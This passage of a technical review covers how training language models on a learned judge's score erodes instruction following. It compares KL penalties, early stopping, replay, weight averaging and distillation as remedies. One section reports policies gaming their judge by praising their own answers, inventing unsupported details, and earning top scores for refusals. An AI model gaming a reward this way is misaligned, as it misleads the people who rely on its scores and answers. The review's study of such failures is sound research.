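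This can happen because prompts share the network's weights, so gains on common prompts can offset losses on rare ones. If the policy chose its answers to each prompt separately, the change on the word-limit prompts would need to gain at least 0.18 points on those same prompts to offset its penalty.

The same calculation shows how much protection a given divergence provides. The table again assumes the starting model obeys 90% of the word limits.

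| Divergence on word-limit prompts | Average if they are 1% of training | Lowest possible compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.0001 | 86% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.001 | 74% |
| 0.51 nats | 0.005 | 50% |
| 1.00 nats | 0.010 | 31% |
| 1.76 nats | 0.018 | 10% |

A small divergence on the word-limit prompts themselves guarantees that compliance stays fairly high, but a small average across all prompts guarantees much less. For example, an average of 0.4 nats is more than 20 times the minimum needed for compliance to fall from 90% to 10%.

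If no training prompt contains a word limit, the policy can lose the ability to follow one without increasing the penalty, which is averaged only over responses to training prompts. The penalty may still help indirectly by limiting changes to shared weights. This would fit the link that Shenfeld and colleagues found between divergence on a new task and forgetting on old ones, though that link is only a tendency. Replay, which adds prompts from earlier training, would bring the missing behavior into the average.

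The penalty also applies to harmless and harmful changes alike. A change in phrasing that adds 0.005 nats of divergence per token adds 5 nats over a 1,000-token answer, almost three times the minimum required for the fall in compliance. Raising β to preserve compliance with the word limit would therefore also suppress many improvements in style or content.

A KL penalty is most useful against changes that require a large divergence on common training prompts, such as a collapse into repetitive or meaningless text. It is less useful when the model can break a constraint by shifting slightly toward answers the starting model already gives.

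### Direct tests of the penalty

Researchers have also tested KL penalties with rewards that do not come from a separate judge. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models earned rewards for being certain of their own answers. In *UpSkill* (2026), the reward encouraged varied answers. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), models learned tasks requiring many steps. The table combines these tests with the earlier ones.

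| Test | Penalty weight | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, reward model | Several | No measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence |
| Liu and colleagues, 14B judge without reasoning | 0.001–0.1 | The reference score declined at every weight |
| Chen and colleagues, right-or-wrong rewards | 0.05 | Little change, except in Llama models trained on constraints |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical rubrics | 0.005–0.04 | Most of the lost appropriateness returned at 0.04, but coverage fell |
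| Yoon and colleagues, constraints alone | 0.05 | Quality returned to its original level, but most of the gain in compliance disappeared |
| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | 0.005 | Moderately less collapse in a 1.5B model |
| *UpSkill* | 1 | Prevented a collapse in performance in one of three models |
| *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* | Not given | No noticeable effect on task success during training |

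The penalty weights are not directly comparable, because the rewards have different scales and implementations calculate the penalty differently. Still, the penalty sometimes helped when training would otherwise have collapsed. When the problem was a gradual shift toward what the reward favored, weak penalties did little, and penalties strong enough to help also removed some of the intended gains.

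None of these tests varied the penalty while training on a learned judge's score and measuring IFEval or IFBench. Nemotron-Cascade 2 comes closest. It used a weight of 0.03 and had a negligible effect on instruction following, but its judge stage was also very short. Repeating the original Nemotron-Cascade judge stage with several penalty weights would provide the missing comparison. Plotting IFEval against ArenaHard for each run would show whether the penalty preserves more instruction following at the same level of chat quality or only reduces the gain in chat quality.

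### Stopping early

Developers can also limit divergence by training for fewer steps. In the idealized update described earlier, stopping after time t gives the same policy as a penalty of weight 1/t. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as early stopping.

How well this works depends on the conflict. If violations always score half a point higher and scores do not otherwise differ, the average score rises in proportion to the number of violations. Stopping halfway through the improvement in score then saves exactly half of the lost compliance. The trade-off is better in case (c), where violations have the same average score as compliant answers but vary more:

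| Training time | Average score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 7% |

Compliance fell by 10 percentage points over the first 0.34 points of score gain and by 27 percentage points over the last 0.29. Stopping at time 1 would keep more than a third of the final score gain and avoid most of the loss in compliance.

Early stopping has an advantage over a penalty in limiting spillover, because a penalty measures change only on the training prompts. A long run can keep changing the answers to other prompts without increasing the penalty, while fewer updates leave less opportunity for change on any prompt. Early stopping is still only a rough safeguard, since a few large updates can do as much damage as many small ones.

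Guo and colleagues limited the number of steps for which they trained DeepSeek-R1 with a preference reward. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but they added general instruction data and the reward models' scores only in the last 400. They found that more steps with the preference reward could lead the policy to exploit it. Over the whole stage, the model's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and its IFEval score from 78.1 to 83.3.

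The KL penalty probably did little to limit how far the model moved overall. Guo and colleagues gave the penalty a very low weight, and in the first stage they replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. They kept most of the same settings in the second stage. After each replacement, the penalty measured divergence only from the new reference, so it could slow the policy but not hold it near where it started. The short preference phase was therefore probably the more important limit.

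The IFEval result shows that a large model can improve on both measures in a stage that includes a short period of training on reward models. It does not show that limiting this period to 400 steps protected instruction following, because the published scores come from before and after the full 1,700 steps. Scores from just before the preference reward began, and from a run that used it for more than 400 steps, would show whether the limit helped.

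## Replay, combined rewards, weight averaging and distillation as remedies

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far the policy moves, regardless of which behavior is changing. Other remedies train the model on behavior worth keeping, or repair the model afterwards. Of these, only the later constraint training in Nemotron-Cascade, which uses a gated reward, has clearly reversed a loss of instruction following that arose during training on a learned judge's score. Researchers tested most of the others on different causes of forgetting, or measured other abilities.

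### Mixing in pretraining text

OpenAI's InstructGPT used an early form of replay in 2022. Its developers found that training on a reward model's score lowered results on public benchmarks of other language tasks, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. They added a third term to the training objective:

maximize: expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining text x

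The new term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text, as in pretraining, and γ sets its weight. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to reduce drift more than a KL penalty alone does. The developers report that the term greatly reduced the benchmark losses without making human raters like the answers less, although performance on reading comprehension and translation stayed below the original GPT-3's.

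The pretraining term counters spillover by continuing to train the shared weights on an old task. It does not resolve a score conflict, because it leaves the judge's scores unchanged. Pretraining text also contains few requests with word limits, so the term is better suited to protecting knowledge and translation than to protecting compliance with instructions. It requires access to the pretraining data and extra computation at every training step.

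### Averaging the weights before and after training

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared a range of remedies on OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model with public pretraining data. The policy generated several answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension fell. Performance on common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell too.

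The remedies included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, distillation from the starting model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. All of them reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the models before and after training:

θ_avg = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

Here θ₀ is the starting model's weights and θ is the trained policy's. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, an α of 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change that training made, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52. They recommend this α, which reduced forgetting in their tests without lowering the reward.

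Averaging needs no extra data, and because it happens after training, a developer can try many values of α without retraining. In the same setting, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. This is probably because the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The layer-wise version divides the network's 26 layers into three blocks and gives each its own α. It keeps the mean of the three values fixed and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Lin and colleagues developed it after finding that averaging only the lowest block could improve both the reward and the older abilities. They suggest that both kinds of task use the same low-level features, such as representations of words, and that averaging combines features from the two models. Their supporting proof covers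 a simplified classifier, not a transformer.

Layer-wise averaging gave a better trade-off than a single α. It did slightly worse with six or nine blocks than with three, probably because the search began to overfit the reward. On Zephyr 7B, a preference-trained chat model, layer-wise averaging raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. The win-rate gain could be chance, since AlpacaEval 2 has only about 800 prompts, but there was no sign of a loss in chat quality.

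None of these benchmarks tests compliance with stated constraints, and averaging may help less when the score conflicts with those constraints. If the weights change only a little, averaging them roughly averages the log-probabilities of each answer. The result is then proportional to π₀ × exp(αs/β), which is the ideal policy for a KL penalty of weight β/α. In case (b), where violations score half a point higher, an α of 0.2 would bring compliance back from 42% to 61% but lose about four-fifths of the gain in score. Raising the KL penalty to β/α would have the same effect. The advantage Lin and colleagues found must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, most likely reduced spillover.

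### Replaying general tasks

Developers can also replay tasks instead of pretraining text. As described earlier, the KL penalty measures change only on the current task's prompts. Phan and colleagues address this weakness with RECAP, which mixes general tasks, such as locating objects in images, into reasoning training and adjusts the weight of each objective during training.

For each objective, RECAP averages the loss over the last W steps (μ) and over the W steps before those (μ′). It then calculates three quantities:

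convergence: c = μ′ / μ

instability: i = σ / (μ + μ′)

weight of objective k = K × exp((cₖ + iₖ) / T) / Σⱼ exp((cⱼ + iⱼ) / T)

Here σ measures how much the loss varied over both windows, K is the number of objectives, and T is 5 by default. When an objective's loss is still falling, c is above 1. When the loss has leveled off, c is near 1 and, if the loss is also stable, i is near 0. The rule therefore shifts weight from objectives the model has already mastered, usually the answer format, to those still improving or fluctuating.

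The shift becomes small once most losses level off. In the run Phan and colleagues illustrate, c is close to 1 for many objectives after 100 steps, while i is about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and about 0 for format. Reasoning accuracy then gets exp(0.3/5), or about 1.06, times the weight of format.

The rule would also give slightly less weight to a skill the model is forgetting than to a stable one, which is a drawback for preventing erosion. If the loss on a replayed skill rises by a quarter between windows, c drops to 0.8 and the sum of c and i drops to about 0.88, compared with 1 for a stable skill.

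Phan and colleagues tested RECAP on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which accepts images as well as text. They trained it on reasoning problems, along with replayed data for locating objects and reading text in images. The table shows three of their nine benchmarks.

| Training | Segmentation (LISA) | Visual mathematics (MathVision) | Broad visual reasoning (MMMU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 9.5 | 25.6 |
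| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 22.1 | 31.9 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty of 0.01 | 65.1 | 18.4 | 29.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 25.1 | 34.2 |

Replay with equal weights was enough to restore segmentation (outlining an object in an image). The reweighting mainly recovered the reasoning gains lost with equal weights. Adding a KL penalty to the replay lost more of the reasoning gains and did not help segmentation.

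Training on reasoning alone caused little forgetting, lowering scores on only two of the nine benchmarks, one of them by less than a point. The experiment used no learned judge and did not measure compliance with constraints.

### Replay data from the starting model

Developers often lack a model's original training data, but the model can write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sample text from the starting model before training and add a second term to the loss:

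loss = loss on the new task + λ × average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) over text that π₀ wrote

Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one averages over the starting model's own text, so it covers whatever that model tends to write.

The method eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on general web text and then on mathematics. Text that the model generated itself preserved its earlier ability about as well as the real pretraining data did.

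Replay failed when the model had little spare capacity. In one experiment, a model with 6 million parameters, trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without this loss. When the replay term was strong, small or heavily trained models did not reach the target for the new language within 100 passes over the data.

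Some released models have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so they could be near this limit. But training on a judge's scores may need less capacity than learning a new language, because a single score carries much less information than the text of an answer.

The effect of replay also depended on the loss. Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model, to write code in a hardware description language. With the KL loss, replaying either the model's own text or another developer's pretraining data almost entirely prevented forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. When they instead trained the model to predict the other developer's data directly, it forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because it was learning yet another new distribution.

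The chat model generated the replay text when given only the marker that begins a document, and it wrote article openings, stories and computer code. Such text resembles pretraining data and contains few user requests, so it is unlikely to cover word limits or required formats well. A developer could instead sample the starting model's answers to prompts with constraints and apply the same loss to those answers.

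### Replaying past successes or past prompts

A policy can also forget while it trains on a fixed set of problems. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the policy's influence on its own training data. If an update makes a correct solution too rare to appear among the sampled answers, every sampled answer to that problem fails. Because the answers all receive the same reward, GRPO has no learning signal for that problem, and the policy may never recover the solution.

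To isolate the effect of data order, one experiment used successful answers from GRPO runs for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings.

Their remedy stores correct answers and adds a small reward (weight 0.1) for keeping them likely. It favors problems that the policy has recently solved less often. They measured forgetting by subtracting the policy's current success rate on each problem from its best rate so far, then averaging over problems. Each cell below compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus replay.

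| Model and task | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

Shen and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty across several learning rates on mathematics. Ordinary training collapsed at the two highest rates. The penalty did not reliably prevent this, but training with replay stayed stable. The penalty also gave smaller gains and more forgetting than replay at the same learning rate. The penalty did better on programming, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts.

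A KL penalty can preserve only what the starting model already does, so it does not protect solutions that the policy discovers during training. When a model is trained against a learned judge, however, the skill at risk is usually one that the starting model already has, such as keeping to a word limit. Replay's advantage over a penalty could therefore be smaller in that setting. Shen and colleagues measured the loss of solutions when a program determined the reward, not the loss of instruction following under a learned judge.

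Storing answers does not always help. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained models on sequences of reasoning tasks and compared two kinds of replay. One reused answers from an earlier policy. The other stored only the old prompts and had the current policy answer them again. On a sequence of ten algorithmic tasks, Qwen3 4B finished with these average scores:

| Training | Average score |
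|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 49.9 |
| Old prompts with stored answers | 47.5 |
| Old prompts with fresh answers | 63.3 |
| All tasks together | 65.3 |

Shen and colleagues had better results with stored answers, perhaps because they kept only correct ones and added a supervised loss on them with a small weight.

Fresh answers helped mainly by improving learning rather than retention. Luo and colleagues broke down each method's effect on the final average across five task sequences. Replay with fresh answers added 4.9 points through learning the current task and 2.4 through a head start on later ones, but lost 0.9 through effects on earlier tasks. A KL penalty added 5.4 points by protecting earlier tasks but lost 5.0 by slowing new learning. Without replay, models forgot only about 2.5 points per earlier task, so either method had little to recover.

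When a model is trained on a judge's score, replaying old prompts with fresh answers would mean including prompts with constraints. If the same judge scored those answers and favored ones that violated the constraints, replay would give training more chances to lower compliance. So a program would have to check the constraints instead of the judge.

### Adding the missing tasks and their rewards

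Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Vero* how much the mixture of tasks can matter. They used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train models that answer questions about images. Their data cover six categories: charts, science, spatial reasoning, general knowledge, locating and counting objects, and captioning and instruction following. They score each answer with a suitable check, such as an exact match, the overlap between two boxes, or the share of constraints satisfied. A language model, Qwen3 32B, scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

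The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on three benchmarks of open-ended answers and instruction following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.8 |
| Five categories, without captions and instruction following | 26.8 |
| Same, with guidelines in the system prompt and a marked final answer | 47.7 |
| All six categories | 70.6 |

Without the sixth category, the policy learned to give terse answers to every request, even those that called for a full description. No learned judge rewarded this, so it is a clear case of spillover. The fall is much larger than in the earlier experiments with program-based rewards.

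It shows that a narrow reward can severely damage instruction following even without a learned judge, which weakens one argument for blaming Nemotron-Cascade's loss on its judge. But here the damage occurred because most of the training tasks had short answers, and the policy learned to answer other requests the same way. Nemotron-Cascade's judge scored complete chat responses, so its training did not teach the same habit.

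Sarch and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on one category at a time. Training on any of the other five categories lowered the score for captions and instruction following, by 16 to 36 points in Qwen2.5-VL and by 7 to 14 in the newer Qwen3-VL. Training on an equal mixture of all six raised the scores in every category with the same total number of examples, so the remedy required only suitable prompts and rewards.

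Adding the prompts was not enough by itself. When Sarch and colleagues trained on all six categories but scored every answer with a mathematics checker, the average score for captions and instruction following was only 34.3. The checker could not measure whether a caption was good or a constraint was satisfied.

Part of the rise to 70.6 may reflect the training judge's scoring tendencies, because Sarch and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3 32B, or a related model that can read images for the benchmarks that needed a judge. This overlap matters less for the recovery from 26.8, because terse answers to requests for descriptions are an obvious failure.

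In early runs, the new judge also led the policy to praise its own answers for satisfying the request and to invent details, such as exact distances in pixels, that a screenshot could not establish. Sarch and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest score to any answer that evaluated itself, and report that strict instructions like this were enough to stop the problem. Similar warnings did not stop the Llama policy from earning top scores for refusals, so this fix may depend on the judge and on how obvious the trick is.

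*VerIF* (2025) also combines program checks with a judge's verdicts, in this case for following instructions in text. Such combinations can address both spillover and score conflict, as long as the judge's preferences cannot outweigh a broken constraint. Nemotron-Cascade's gated reward ensured this for constraints that a program could check. Grouping the criteria in a rubric has a similar but weaker effect.

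### Distilling from an earlier model

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes an answer and a teacher model assesses every token of it. The reward for each token is

log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher. Suppose the policy has written 95 words of a summary with a 100-word limit. It starts another long sentence, to which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher only 0.1. The reward at that point is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8. A judge's score for the whole summary would not show where it went wrong.

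This reward, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the negative of KL(π ‖ π_T). The method is therefore a KL penalty with no judge's score, measured against a teacher instead of the usual starting model. The teacher can be any model whose token probabilities are available, including an earlier version of the policy.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports a direct test on IFEval. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on them, in some runs mixing in the original model's answers to chat prompts. It then distilled the original Qwen3 8B into the fine-tuned model, using chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

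| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| Same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replaying chat answers prevented most of the loss on IFEval, and distillation recovered 4 of the remaining 6 points without reducing the model's knowledge of the documents. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a 4-point gain is not far above sampling error. Thinking Machines did not report distilling the model that had fallen to 45%, which would have been a harder test.

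No proportion of chat data kept the IFEval score at its original level. Even fine-tuning Qwen3 32B only on its own answers lowered its score at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts from where it began. Chen and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on answers written before training began did not prevent forgetting.

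Self-generated replay avoided most of this problem by using a KL loss, which compares the two models' full probability distributions at each token. If the models agree, neither this loss nor on-policy distillation produces an update on any batch. Ordinary fine-tuning still produces updates, which only average out to zero.

Distillation also takes less computation than reinforcement learning. In another Thinking Machines experiment, a base model trained by distillation matched a version of itself trained by reinforcement learning in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. However, the developer must already have a good teacher model.

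This requirement creates a difficulty after training on a judge's score, because the starting model obeys more constraints than the trained policy but writes worse chat answers. Distilling from it on general chat prompts would improve the policy's constraint following but worsen its chat answers. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the new knowledge concerned documents that the chat prompts did not mention, so restoring the earlier chat behavior hardly interfered with keeping that knowledge.

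Nemotron-Cascade 2 addresses this difficulty by using several teachers. Yang and colleagues take the strongest intermediate checkpoint in each domain and distill from it on that domain's prompts. The checkpoint saved just after constraint training can then teach constraint following, while other checkpoints teach other skills. Prompts that call for both good prose and a strict format still need a single teacher, so a developer must decide which skill takes priority.

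Yang and colleagues report that this distillation step efficiently recovered losses that appeared during training. The finished model scored 82.9 on IFBench and 83.5 on ArenaHard v2, compared with 71.5 and 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model. These gaps do not measure the effect of distillation, because the fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning stages also differed. Distillation came before the judge stage, so it could not have repaired any damage from that stage. A fair test would take a policy that has already become less compliant through training against a judge, and distill it on constraint prompts with the checkpoint from before the loss as the teacher.

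### How directly researchers have tested each remedy

| Remedy | Route addressed | Evidence | Tested against a learned judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text (InstructGPT) | Spillover | Smaller losses on public benchmarks | Yes, but not for compliance with constraints |
| Weight averaging (Lin and colleagues) | Mainly spillover; also reverses part of a score conflict, at the cost of score | Best trade-off between reward and older language abilities | Yes, but not for compliance with constraints |
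| Replay with reweighting (Phan and colleagues) | Spillover | Segmentation 67.2, against 57.6 without replay | No |
| Self-generated replay (Marek and colleagues) | Spillover | Little forgetting, unless the model lacks spare capacity | No |
| Replay of past successes (Shen and colleagues) | Loss of solutions during training | Less forgetting in seven of eight settings | No |
| Old prompts with fresh answers (Luo and colleagues) | Spillover, though most of the gain came from better learning | Average score 63.3, against 49.9 without replay | No |
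| Open-ended tasks with suitable rewards (Sarch and colleagues) | Spillover | Instruction following and captions 70.6, against 26.8 without them | The judge was part of the remedy, not the cause of the loss |
| Gated constraint reward (Nemotron-Cascade) | Score conflict, spillover, and judge error on verifiable constraints | IFEval 45.5 → 83.3 in the 8B thinking model | Yes |
| Distillation from the original model (Thinking Machines) | Spillover | IFEval 79 → 83 | No; the loss came from fine-tuning on documents |
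| Distillation from several teachers (Yang and colleagues) | Spillover between training stages | IFBench 82.9 in the finished model, after many other changes | Not separately; the judge stage came afterwards |
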